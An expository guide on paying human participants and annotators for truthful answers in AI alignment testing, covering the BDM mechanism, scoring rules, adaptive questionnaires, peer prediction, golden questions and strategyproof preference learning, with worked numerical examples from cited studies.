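The usual way to pay people to state prices truthfully is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, described in 1964. A person owns an item and states the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the person sells at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep the item. The stated price therefore affects whether they sell but not how much they receive if they do.

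Suppose the item is worth exactly $2 to its owner, and the drawn price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $4.

- An owner who states $3 loses out when the draw falls between $2 and $3. At $2.50, for example, they keep an item worth $2 and miss a gain of 50 cents.
- An owner who states $1 loses out when the draw falls between $1 and $2. At $1.40, they sell a $2 item and lose 60 cents.

With any other draw, the result is the same as if they had stated $2. Stating a false price can therefore leave the owner worse off but never better off, whatever their attitude to risk.

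The average cost of a false price is small, however. An owner who states a price s keeps the item with probability s/4 and otherwise sells it, so the average payoff in dollars is

2 × s/4 + (16 − s²)/8 = 2.50 − (s − 2)²/8.

A truthful answer earns $2.50 on average. An answer that is off by a dollar in either direction earns 12.5 cents less, and one that is off by 20 cents earns half a cent less. Widening the range of possible prices shrinks these losses further. The economist Glenn Harrison raised this problem in 1989, when he showed that people whose bids in auction experiments looked far from optimal were often losing very little.

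### The two-dollar card

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, used the BDM mechanism to ask people their selling price for a card that could be exchanged for $2 in cash. The researchers therefore knew that the correct answer was $2, whatever a person's tastes, but without training only 16.7% of people stated a price within 5 cents of that.

Cason and Plott argue that many people mistook the rules for those of a first-price auction, in which sellers receive the price they ask. Under those rules it makes sense to ask for more than $2, because a better price can make up for a lower chance of a sale. With draws between $0 and $4, asking for $3 would give the highest average payoff. If the card had been a mug or a lottery ticket, the experimenter would have recorded $3 as its value to the seller. Cason and Plott conclude that mistakes about the rules can look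 like unusual preferences, and that researchers should not assume choices reveal what people want.

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the task online with 2,575 people. The cards were worth $1 or $3, and the highest possible draw was $4, $5 or $6. Participants read several worked examples and had to correct any wrong answers to questions about the rules before they could continue. Even so, only 15.5% of stated prices matched the card's value, and only 30.9% came within 10% of it. The table gives the average stated prices, calculated from the study's regression, for people who knew they would be paid for one of their six answers.

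| Value of the card | Draws up to $4 | Draws up to $5 | Draws up to $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.48 | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| $3 | $2.71 | $2.92 | $3.17 |

The range from which the random price is drawn should not affect a truthful seller's asking price, but the average asking price rose by about 20 cents for each dollar added to the top of the range. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* also found that the upper limit influenced selling prices, and warns that unrealistically high limits may have biased earlier studies.

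Confusion with a first-price auction would explain why prices rose with the range and why people asked too much for the $1 card. It cannot explain the averages below $3 for the other card, because someone who expects to receive the price they ask has no reason to ask for less than the card is worth. The averages fit better with people shifting their prices towards the middle of the range. If everyone shifted 40% of the way from the card's value to the midpoint, the results would be within 20 cents of every average in the table. The averages alone don't show whether most people shifted their prices a little or a few people shifted them a lot.

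Higher stakes didn't make answers more accurate. Drichoutis and colleagues told some participants that they would certainly receive their winnings, others that they had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance, and a last group that the prices were hypothetical. The average error was between 50% and 55% of the card's value in every group, and the differences were not statistically significant. Payment can make people try harder, but if they have misunderstood the rules, the extra effort may go into the wrong task.

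People priced the cards more accurately when they sold them in a second-price auction, with about 43% of prices within 10% of the card's value. But they asked 16 cents too little on average, whereas people using the BDM mechanism asked 29 cents too much. This fits the earlier suspicion that second-price auctions can lower asking prices.

### Mistakes and the gap between buying and selling prices

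People often want more money to give up an item than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Cason and Plott suggested that confusion about the BDM mechanism, and not only a dislike of losses, might produce this gap. In the buying version, a person states the most they would pay, and buys at the drawn price if it is no higher. A buyer who wrongly expects to pay their own stated price would offer less than the item is worth to them. Suppose everyone values a card at $2 and prices are drawn from $0 to $4. Buyers who made this mistake would offer $1, and sellers who wrongly expected to receive their own stated price would ask for $3, creating a $2 gap.

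*Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested this suggestion with a price-list version of the BDM mechanism, in which people say whether they would trade at each of a series of prices. Some participants correctly priced a card with a known cash value and could calculate what their choices would earn them. The gap between buying and selling prices persisted among these people, so misunderstanding the payment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, people who price a cash card correctly may still fall back on bargaining habits when an item has no obvious value.

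Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results but doubted their explanation. They predicted how people who misread the rules in a particular way would behave in four closely related tasks. The pattern of mistakes that explained the BDM prices could not explain behavior in the other tasks. Their results confirm that the mechanism often fails with inexperienced people, but leave the reason open. A tester therefore can't count on a warning that "this is not a first-price auction" to fix the problem.

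Anyone who uses prices to set the tolerance of an alignment check faces both problems. Suppose one tester asks travellers how much compensation they would want if an assistant stopped asking permission before rebooking, and another asks how much they would pay to make it start asking. Travellers will probably name a larger amount in answer to the first question, and making sure they understand the payment will remove only part of the difference, if any. Testers should ask about a change in the same direction as the one the check is about, and report which direction they used.

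### Paying for probabilities

A tester may want people to state a probability rather than a price, for example how likely they think an agent is to finish a task without deleting a file. A scoring rule pays people according to the probability they state and what then happens. Older scoring rules made truthful answers the best choice only for people who are indifferent to risk. Economists have increasingly replaced them with the binarized scoring rule, in which the chance of winning a fixed prize depends on the answer.

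Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule with students. The computer selected either a red or a blue urn, and the students saw the probability that it would select the red one. They then stated how likely they thought red was. A student who stated q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true probability of red is p, the overall chance of winning is

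p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the answer. It is zero when q equals p, so a truthful answer gives the best chance of winning. The table shows the chances of winning when red has a probability of 80%.

| Stated probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
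| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The proof makes no assumption about people's attitudes to risk. But the economists Healy and Kagel note in a set of slides that it does assume people combine their uncertainty about the event with the chances in the lottery, as the last column does. Students in the main version of the experiment saw only the equivalent of the second and third columns.

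In each of ten rounds, Danz and colleagues first asked students just to report the probability shown on the screen. They told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize, but varied what else each group of about 60 learned. They counted any answer other than the given probability as false.

| What students learned about the payment | False answers | False answers when the probability was not 50% |
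|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, with a short description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Explaining the incentives in full nearly doubled the share of false answers. Another group began with no details about the incentives but saw their chances of winning after each round. They gave false answers 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two, so experience with the payment made them less accurate.

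The table of chances shows why false answers might appeal. Moving from a truthful answer of 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if the urn is blue. This looks like good protection against a blue urn, although it lowers the overall chance of winning by one point. One student kept answering 50% because that gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. In the fully informed group, excluding questions where red had a 50% probability, more than half of the false answers lay between the true probability and 50%.

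The calculator reduced this pull towards the center, so some students had probably struggled to work out the overall chance. Many still gave false answers with the calculator, and Danz and colleagues estimate that some other feature of the incentives caused over a third of the original false answers. In a separate test, they removed the question about beliefs and asked people to choose directly from the pairs of chances. The large majority did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, so at least part of the problem comes from the incentives themselves and not from the wording of the question.

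Real elicitation queries rarely have the answer on the screen, so the same experiment also had students revise their estimates after seeing balls from the chosen urn. When the correct estimate was far from 50%, students who knew the details of the payment answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who knew only that accuracy was best. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with the older quadratic scoring rule, where full information about the payment raised the share of false answers from 25.6% to 39.2%.

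They also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition to see whether the distortion could change a finding. Without the details, men put their chance of coming first in a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally capable women did. With the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than the urn experiment's, because each version had only about 70 people. Judging by the margins of error, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

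Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson also reviewed many experiments of this kind in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024). They divide the experiments into indirect tests, which look at how people behave when they use a payment mechanism, and direct tests, which look at how people respond to the incentives alone. They conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers.

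Payment can still improve the data. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which payment of any kind gave better data than none, and incentive-compatible rules gave better data than other payment rules. More recent evidence is less favourable. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, in which complex payment rules did not always produce better data than asking people for their beliefs without extra pay. A tester should therefore include an unpaid group in the pilot, since the payment may not be worth its cost.

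If the tester uses a scoring rule, the safest version in the urn experiment was to say truthfully that accuracy gives the best chance, describe the rule briefly, and leave out the table of chances. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about omitting the description too, because people who don't know the incentives can't respond to them. Only one of the 60 students who received no description asked for the full rule when the researchers offered it after the session. The group's good answers probably came from trust in the instructions, which a tester would lose by making the same promise about a rule that wasn't incentive-compatible.

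### Paying for one question drawn at random

Paying for every answer is expensive and can cause the answers to affect one another. Someone who has already won $20 may take more risks on the next question, and someone who expects payment for ten lotteries may treat them as a portfolio. In an experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues, people chose safer lotteries when they were paid for every choice, as long as neither option was a guaranteed amount.

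The usual solution is to draw one question at the end and pay only for that one. Ellis and Huang paid people this way when comparing instructions with choices. This should encourage honesty because only the answer to the drawn question affects the payment. A false answer to one question makes the possible prize for that question worse and leaves the others unchanged. Anyone who prefers a better prize in one case, with the rest unchanged, should therefore answer truthfully. In their review of earlier research, Drichoutis and colleagues credit a general version of this argument to Azrieli and colleagues (2018).

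The argument can fail if people treat the whole questionnaire as one large lottery. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Many people have preferences like these. The tester asks about the first pair as one of four questions and pays for one of the four at random. If the other three pay nothing, choosing the certain $30 gives a 25% chance of $30 over the whole session, and choosing the risky option gives a 20% chance of $40. Someone who treats the session as one lottery will therefore choose the risky option, although they would have taken the $30 if that had been the only question.

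Someone who treats each question as though it were the only one will take the $30, and the payment works. Drichoutis and colleagues cite theory and experiments in support of this defence, but how the questions appear on the screen seems to matter. Brown and Healy (2018) found that showing all the choices together in a list may stop people from treating each one separately, and that putting them on separate screens in random order may restore this. Freeman and Mayraz (2019) found that people consistently took more risks when a choice was part of a list than when it stood alone. The difference remained even when people knew in advance which choice would count, so the list itself must have affected their answers, not just the random payment.

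Random payment also lowers the average stake per answer, to 20 cents in a 50-question study with a $10 prize. This may matter less than it seems. Drichoutis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a 1% chance of payment produced valuations statistically indistinguishable from those with certain payment, and lower than those in an unpaid group. People apparently exaggerate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, and even a small chance of having to pay can reduce this. In the card experiment, by contrast, people made errors about a known sum of money, and no level of payment corrected those errors.

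### Questionnaires that react to the answers

A tester can ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the previous answers. Finding a value between $0 and $1 to the nearest cent takes about 100 questions if the tester tries every price, but only seven if each question halves the remaining range. An alignment test that has to learn a person's reward function from a few comparisons would naturally choose its questions this way. But random-question payment is sound only if an answer doesn't change what the other questions offer, and adaptive questionnaires violate that condition.

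*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows how people could profit from answering dishonestly when their answers determine whether they are asked more questions. In one example, an experimenter offers a choice between a lottery and a sure sum, raises the sum until the person takes it, and then pays for one of the questions asked, chosen at random. Suppose the lottery gives a 45% chance of $1, the sum rises from 10 cents in steps of 10 cents, and the person cares only about the average payout. An honest person takes the money at 50 cents, after choosing the lottery four times, and earns (4 × 45 + 50)/5 = 46 cents on average. Holding out for 80 cents raises the average to (7 × 45 + 80)/8, or about 49 cents, and waiting for the full dollar raises it to 50.5 cents. The experimenter would then conclude that this person values a 45% chance of a dollar at nearly a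 dollar.

Another of their examples, restated here with weather in place of abstract events, needs only two questions. A person who thinks there is a 70% chance that tomorrow will be dry first chooses between a bet that pays $1 if it is dry and one that pays $1 if it rains. The experimenter then makes the chosen bet less attractive to find out how strongly the person believes in that outcome.

| First answer | Second question | Average payout, first answer | Average payout, best second answer | Average when one question is drawn |
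|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry" (honest) | $0.75 if dry or $1.50 if it rains | $0.70 | $0.525 | $0.61 |
| "Rain" (false) | $1.50 if dry or $0.75 if it rains | $0.30 | $1.05 | $0.68 |

The false answer costs 40 cents if the first question counts but gains more than 50 cents if the second does. Paying only for the final question would make lying even more attractive here.

Echenique and Prasad are optimistic that experimenters can deal with this. For the rising offers, they show that under fairly mild assumptions the experimenter can work out a person's true value from their best stopping point. But this requires people with different values to stop at different points, and in the numerical example above everyone who cares only about averages should wait for the full dollar. It also requires people to manipulate the questionnaire skilfully, which seems hard for participants who often misprice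 a $2 card.

They also show that a payment based only on the final decision can be designed to reward honesty even if the experimenter halves the range each time. For beliefs about several possible events, they give an adaptive procedure that keeps the possible gain from lying within a small limit chosen in advance. It needs only slightly more questions than the fastest methods that assume honesty. For more general preferences, their guaranteed method is an exhaustive search, and the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of quantities to be learned.

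When measuring a single value, a tester can avoid the problem by fixing the paid question before the session. In the example with rising offers, the tester draws one sum from the full list, seals it in an envelope, and then asks questions in whatever order is fastest. If the sealed sum is at least the amount at which the person switched, they receive it. Otherwise, they play the lottery. This is the BDM mechanism with the switching point as the stated price. The person can no longer change the sum by holding out for a higher offer, but they still have to understand that.

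Echenique and Prasad do not report whether people manipulate such questionnaires. Most annotators know too little about the algorithm to work out a strategy, so simpler forms of steering seem more likely. An annotator who notices that calling a reply "unsafe" always brings up three more questions has a reason to call it safe, particularly if they are paid per reply. Giving every answer the same number of follow-up questions removes that reason. Hiding the adaptive sequence among unrelated questions also makes it harder to exploit. The tester can do this without deceiving anyone by telling participants that some questions depend on earlier answers.

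### Trying the method on known values first

Before using an elicitation method to learn what people want, a tester can try it on a value the tester has set. If the method can't recover that known value, its results for unknown values don't deserve much trust. Comprehension questions are not enough, because the people who mispriced the cards in Drichoutis and colleagues' study had already answered such questions and had their mistakes corrected.

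The island gridworld could supply the known values. The tester tells participants that they will earn whatever the agent earns, and that each ordinary cell costs 1 cent and each water cell 21 cents. A water cell therefore costs 20 cents more than an ordinary one, so a detour around it is worth taking if it adds fewer than 20 cells. Participants state the longest detour the agent should take, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tester then draws a detour length at random, and the agent takes the detour if it is no longer than the stated limit. If a participant states 60, the agent may take a 50-cell detour, which earns the participant 30 cents less than crossing the water. If a participant states 5, the agent may cross the water to avoid a 10-cell detour, which earns the participant 10 cents less than taking the detour.

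The known values should lie well away from the middle of the scale. In the urn experiment, false answers were much less common when the true probability was 50%, because a pull towards the center doesn't change the answer there. With the island's original points, the correct limit is 49 cells, so people who picked the middle of the scale would appear to understand the task. Two versions would work better, one with a correct limit of 20 and another with a correct limit of 80 (where a water cell costs 81 cents). If the average answers are 32 and 68, people are moving 40% of the way to the midpoint.

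The tester could try to reverse this shift mathematically, but the correction would be right only if people's answers about their own values shift in the same way, so changing the method is safer. The tester might remove the numerical scale and ask people to choose between pairs of routes, then check whether the points where they switch are closer to 20 and 80. The tester can also show half the pilot group what each answer would earn and give the other half only a brief description of the payment. If the first half does worse, as in the urn experiment, the tester should leave those details out of the main study.

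Payment is harder to arrange when the questions are about what people want, because the answer has to decide something they will receive. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said how much they would pay for a better reply, but they didn't have to pay it. A tester could make annotators pay by giving each of them $5 and the worse of two drafts of a letter they need to write. Each annotator would state the most they would pay to exchange it for the better draft, and would make the exchange at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher than the amount they stated. This works only if they have a use for the letter. Someone judging how an assistant treated a stranger receives nothing that depends on the answer, so the tester would need another basis for payment, such as a comparison with other people's answers.

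Recovering the known values also doesn't prove that the method works for unknown ones, as the persistent gap between buying and selling prices shows. To check for this gap, the tester can ask some participants how many extra cells they would accept to keep the agent dry, and ask others how many cells a shortcut would have to save before they let it get wet. If both groups recover the known limits but give different limits of their own, better instructions are unlikely to remove the difference, and the tolerance has to allow for both answers.

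## Paying for honest effort when no correct answer is known

A tester can pay people for accurate forecasts because the forecast event later happens or doesn't. No later event shows whether someone correctly judged that an AI assistant was too blunt with a stranger. An annotator can therefore save effort by answering without reading the replies, or read carefully but misreport their opinion because they care how the AI system turns out. These problems need separate remedies, and paying for signs of effort can reward misreporting.

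Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules for questions whose answers nobody can verify. Forming a judgment takes effort, so someone who earns the same either way has no financial reason to form one. These rules therefore make a person's pay depend on other people's answers. Lehmann advises against them wherever the tester can compare answers with the truth, even if only for a small, randomly chosen share of the questions.

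### Paying people to agree

The simplest rule pays annotators when their answers match. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two players labelled the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Likewise, an annotator who spots a subtle lie in a model's reply that most people miss would earn more by calling the reply honest.

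Annotators could also collect the full payment if they all always chose the reply on the left. An annotator who was the only one to read the replies would gain nothing by it. Economists call this an equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare people's answers in less direct ways. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies it to language models instead of people, describes the underlying idea that honest and informative answers better predict other people's answers. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version that combines a bonus with a penalty, for use with comparisons.

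Suppose Ann compares reply A with reply B, Ben compares C with B, and Cat compares C with A. Each says whether the first or second reply in their pair is better. Ann gains $1 if her answer matches Ben's and loses $1 if it matches Cat's. If she thinks A is better than B, then A is probably a good reply and B a poor one, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. That makes Ben more likely than Cat to answer "first", so Ann can expect to earn more by honestly answering "first".

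The table shows her payment if A is better than B and everyone who reads the replies sees their true order. The three possible orders are equally likely.

| True order, best first | Ben's answer | Cat's answer | Ann says "first" (honest) | Ann says "second" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Second | Second | $0 | $0 |
| A, C, B | First | Second | +$1 | −$1 |
| C, A, B | First | First | $0 | $0 |

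Ann gains 33 cents on average by being honest and loses 33 cents by lying. If all three annotators judge their pairs correctly only 80% of the time, her average gain from honesty falls to 12 cents. Answering without reading earns nothing on average, so reading is worthwhile only if she values the time it takes at less than 12 cents. To raise her average gain from honesty to about $2, the tester would have to increase the bonus and the penalty to about $17 each.

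If everyone always answers "first", Ann matches both Ben and Cat, so the bonus and penalty cancel out. She wouldn't gain by changing her answer, so this is still an equilibrium, but it pays less than honesty. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

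Annotators would earn exactly as much as honest ones if they all named the worse reply every time, because their answers would match just as often. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) argues that no truthful payment rule can avoid this kind of equilibrium unless its designer knows what the annotators believed beforehand. Annotators are unlikely to coordinate on naming the worse reply, and a few questions with obvious answers would expose them if they did.

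Shared shortcuts are a more realistic danger. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all pick the longer reply. They agree perfectly about the order, so each earns 33 cents on average without reading anything, compared with 12 cents for honest reading that is right 80% of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an annotator observes only which reply in a pair seems better. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves a similar result for other peer-prediction rules. Under those rules, everyone can earn more by reporting an easily obtained, low-quality signal than by telling the truth, even if careful work takes no effort. Lehmann also cites a 2014 experiment in which online workers settled on untruthful answers that paid better.

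The rule also assumes that Ann's preference is evidence of what others prefer. If she likes blunt replies and knows that most people don't, she will predict Ben's and Cat's answers better by ignoring her own taste. A tester who wants to know how many people like blunt replies would then undercount them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum (2004) to reward honest answers when no correct answer is known. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. They also earn more for accurate predictions.

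Suppose a tester asks whether an assistant overstepped when it rebooked a flight. Everyone initially believes that the share of people who think so is either 40% or 10%, with equal probability. Someone who thinks the assistant overstepped takes their own view as evidence for the higher figure, so they raise its probability to 80% and predict that 34% of people will say yes. Someone who thinks it didn't overstep lowers the probability of the higher figure to 40% and predicts 22%.

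| Actual share saying yes | Average prediction | Actual ÷ predicted share for "yes" | Actual ÷ predicted share for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26.8% | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 0.43 | 1.17 |

A person who thinks the assistant overstepped considers the first row four times as likely as the second, so they expect "yes" to earn more. They should answer "yes" even though they know they are in the minority either way. A person who disagrees should answer "no", mainly because "yes" does so badly in the second row.

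This reasoning is hard for annotators. Many people misprice a card worth exactly $2 even under a much simpler payment rule, and few could work out the table above. Evidence that such rules make people more truthful is sparse and weak. Lehmann attributes this mainly to the rules' complexity and doesn't yet recommend using them.

Simpler rules have had some success with forecasts. In a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Those who earned more for predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, were more accurate than those with no such incentive. Lehmann notes that participants may have treated the superforecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth. A tester could pay annotators to predict the verdict of a careful panel, but their answers would show what they expect the panel to say, which may differ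 from what they themselves want.

### Hidden questions with known answers

Another way to pay for effort is to mix in questions whose answers the tester already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need nearly certain answers and should look like all the others. If people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the annotator tried. Annotators who can spot the known questions can save their effort for them. The researchers also recommend using a few dozen to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

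They found suitable questions by using a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then picking the pairs with the most certain predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human choice over 90% of the time.

They then compared these hidden questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 paid annotators. For each type, they measured the gap in accuracy on the remaining questions between people who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the hidden questions, which suggests that hidden questions are better for identifying careful annotators. The experiment does not show whether paying a bonus for them makes annotators more careful, since that would require a comparison with people who were not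 offered one.

Hidden questions also miss carelessness that affects only difficult cases. An annotator who skims can still reject an obviously dangerous reply but guess whether another was slightly too pushy. If a reward model selects the questions, the tester should also have people check them, or annotators may lose money for disagreeing with the model's mistakes.

### Paying for repeated answers

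Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two checks that work without known answers. An expert can judge some of the same pairs, or the annotator can judge some pairs twice without being told which. Their model assumes that an annotator treats a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the questions carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The probability that two answers match is then

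P(match) = (1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how informative the check is. For repeated questions, c is close to 1 if careful people nearly always repeat their answers. For an expert's check, c is small when the choice between the replies is close.

The table uses c = 0.98 for repeated questions and c = 0.16 for the expert. The expert value is for close calls, assuming that careful annotators and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing one particular reply.

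| Questions answered carefully | Matches own earlier answer | Matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 58% |
| 80% | 89% | 56% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The expert can barely tell a careful annotator from one who answers at random. On three of the four datasets the researchers analysed, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 answers per annotator to keep the risk of a wrong verdict reasonably low. A company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the annotation, but it would then need a way to check their work.

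*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares two ways of basing pay on these checks: a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold, and pay that rises with the share of matching answers. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it observed effort directly, partly because annotators who dislike risk need compensation for the chance of an unlucky result. Once there are many checks, quadrupling them cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. Annotators who expect a fixed bonus can ease off until they are only far enough above the threshold to be safe. The researchers prove these rates and illustrate them with simulated annotators whose costs and attitudes to risk they chose themselves.

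The weak point is the assumption that careless annotators answer as if tossing a coin. Someone who always picks the longer reply will match their own answers every time and earn slightly more than a careful annotator who occasionally wavers. Reversing the order of the replies catches people who always choose the one on the left, but not those who go by length. The tester can catch them with hidden questions in which the longer reply is clearly worse, so the two methods work better together.

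### Effort and truthfulness in one model

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat an annotator's strategy as a choice about both effort and truthfulness. In their principal-agent model, the principal (the tester) designs the payment, and each agent (an annotator) decides how hard to work on a comparison and whether to report the result honestly. They propose three properties that a good payment rule should have:

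- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility. In the usual sense of these terms, annotators should not be able to settle into an equilibrium of answering without looking.
- ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility (ω is the Greek letter omega). Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility normally means that each annotator does best by being honest if the others are honest.
- Effort competitiveness, which concerns whether working hard pays well enough to compete with doing less.

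On this reading, the bonus and penalty in Ann's example have the second property under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, but they lack the first because always answering "first" remains an equilibrium. They have the third if the average gain is enough to compensate for the effort of reading. Manyika and colleagues propose a new rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, and say they hope to prove that it has all three properties. Testers can't rely on the rule until there is a proof.

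### When exaggeration pays

The methods so far assume that annotators care only about their pay and effort. Some annotators, such as employees of the company whose system is being checked or campaigners who want AI systems to be more cautious, may also care about the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence what the AI system learns. It calls a learning method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

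Suppose Ann wants an assistant to rebook cancelled flights immediately, and Ben and Cat want it to ask first. Each values their preferred behaviour one point above the alternative. The tester asks each of them to make many similar comparisons, uses the formula with β = 1 to infer how strongly they feel, and adds up the results.

| | Ann's choices for rebooking immediately | Ann's inferred preference | Ben and Cat's combined preference | Result |
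|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 73% | 1 point | 2 points | Ask first |
| Ann exaggerates | 95% | 3 points | 2 points | Rebook immediately |

Paying Ann when her answers to a repeated question match would encourage her to express her real view more consistently than she feels it. She could do this without claiming a view she doesn't hold. Her answers would match about 61% of the time if she were honest and 91% if she exaggerated.

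Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can do much more damage than this. In their example, the annotator slightly prefers an option that is nearly worthless to everyone. She claims to care intensely about a feature that this option has in abundance, though nobody, including her, values it. An existing learning method then chooses the option, and the total value to the group falls from almost the maximum to almost nothing.

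Their main result is that preventing all such manipulation has a high price. With k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. It implies that if a rule can choose among three or more options and nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, the rule must always follow one particular voter. (Rules that use chance allow mixtures of such dictatorships and choices between two fixed options, but do no better in the worst case.)

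A group can lose value when one annotator always decides. Suppose Ann decides for herself, Ben and Cat. She values option X at 1 point and Y at 0.99, while Ben and Cat each value X at 0 and Y at 1. Ann picks X, which is worth 1 point in total, although Y is worth 2.99.

When there are only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof and doesn't need a dictator. It would have stopped Ann's exaggeration about the flights, because she has one vote however strongly she claims to feel. But it also ignores real strength of feeling. If Ann really did value immediate rebooking three points more, rebooking would be the better choice by total value, and the majority would still overrule her.

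As a compromise, the researchers propose estimating how much each annotator values each feature of the system's behaviour and taking the median for each feature. An annotator on one side of the median can't move it further in their favour by exaggerating. With limited data, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks as each annotator answers more questions. The loss in total value also shrinks with more annotators, as long as each answers enough questions.

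These guarantees assume that the AI system can adjust each feature independently of the others. This is often untrue of flight bookings, where the cheapest flight may also arrive latest. The paper is also purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real annotators exaggerate. Most paid annotators probably have little stake in the outcome, and even less if they don't know which company made each system. If people with a stake must take part, the tester can calculate the result twice, once from average strengths and once from medians, and investigate if a few annotators account for the difference.

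### Which results involved people

| Source | Proved | Calculated from data or simulated | Tried on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other shared strategy pays more | Incentives for honesty in existing data on sushi preferences | No |
| Liu, Cai and colleagues | How quickly a pass-or-fail bonus improves with more checks | Selection of hidden questions from six datasets | 90 annotators |
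| *How Humans Help LLMs* | Proportional pay improves faster than a bonus | Both kinds of check on four datasets | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Strategyproof methods can lose most of the achievable value | No | No |

The theorems assume that people understand the payment and respond to it perfectly, so a tester should run a pilot comparing any of these methods with a flat fee before using it.

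### Annotators with no view to report

At best, these methods get people to put in effort and report honestly what they find. If someone has no view about how pushy an assistant should be, payment can't reveal one. Paying for agreement rewards guessing what others will say, and paying for consistency rewards remembering the first answer, so either can make a non-attitude look like a settled judgment. Payment may persuade people to think longer, but a preference formed on the spot can still depend on how the question is worded.

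The tester can at least avoid paying people to hide that they have no view. In Ann's example, guessing earns nothing on average and honest reading earns 12 cents. If "no opinion" earned a guaranteed 5 cents, people without a view would do better to say so than to guess. Those with a view would still do better to read and answer, as long as they valued the effort of reading at less than 7 cents.

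## Checking answers for consistency and handling contradictions

A tester without an answer key can still check whether one person's answers are consistent. The usual checks are to repeat a question, look for circular preferences, include an option that is plainly worse, and ask for the same judgment in a second format. Repeating a question comes first because the other results are hard to interpret without it. If someone chooses A over B but scores B higher, the tester needs to know how often that person contradicts themselves when asked the same question twice in the same format.

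### Repeating a question after a delay

The tester shows people the same pair of replies twice, with other questions in between and the replies' positions swapped the second time. Someone who guesses will contradict themselves about half the time. Someone who always picks the reply on the left will contradict themselves every time, but would have looked perfectly consistent if the positions had stayed the same.

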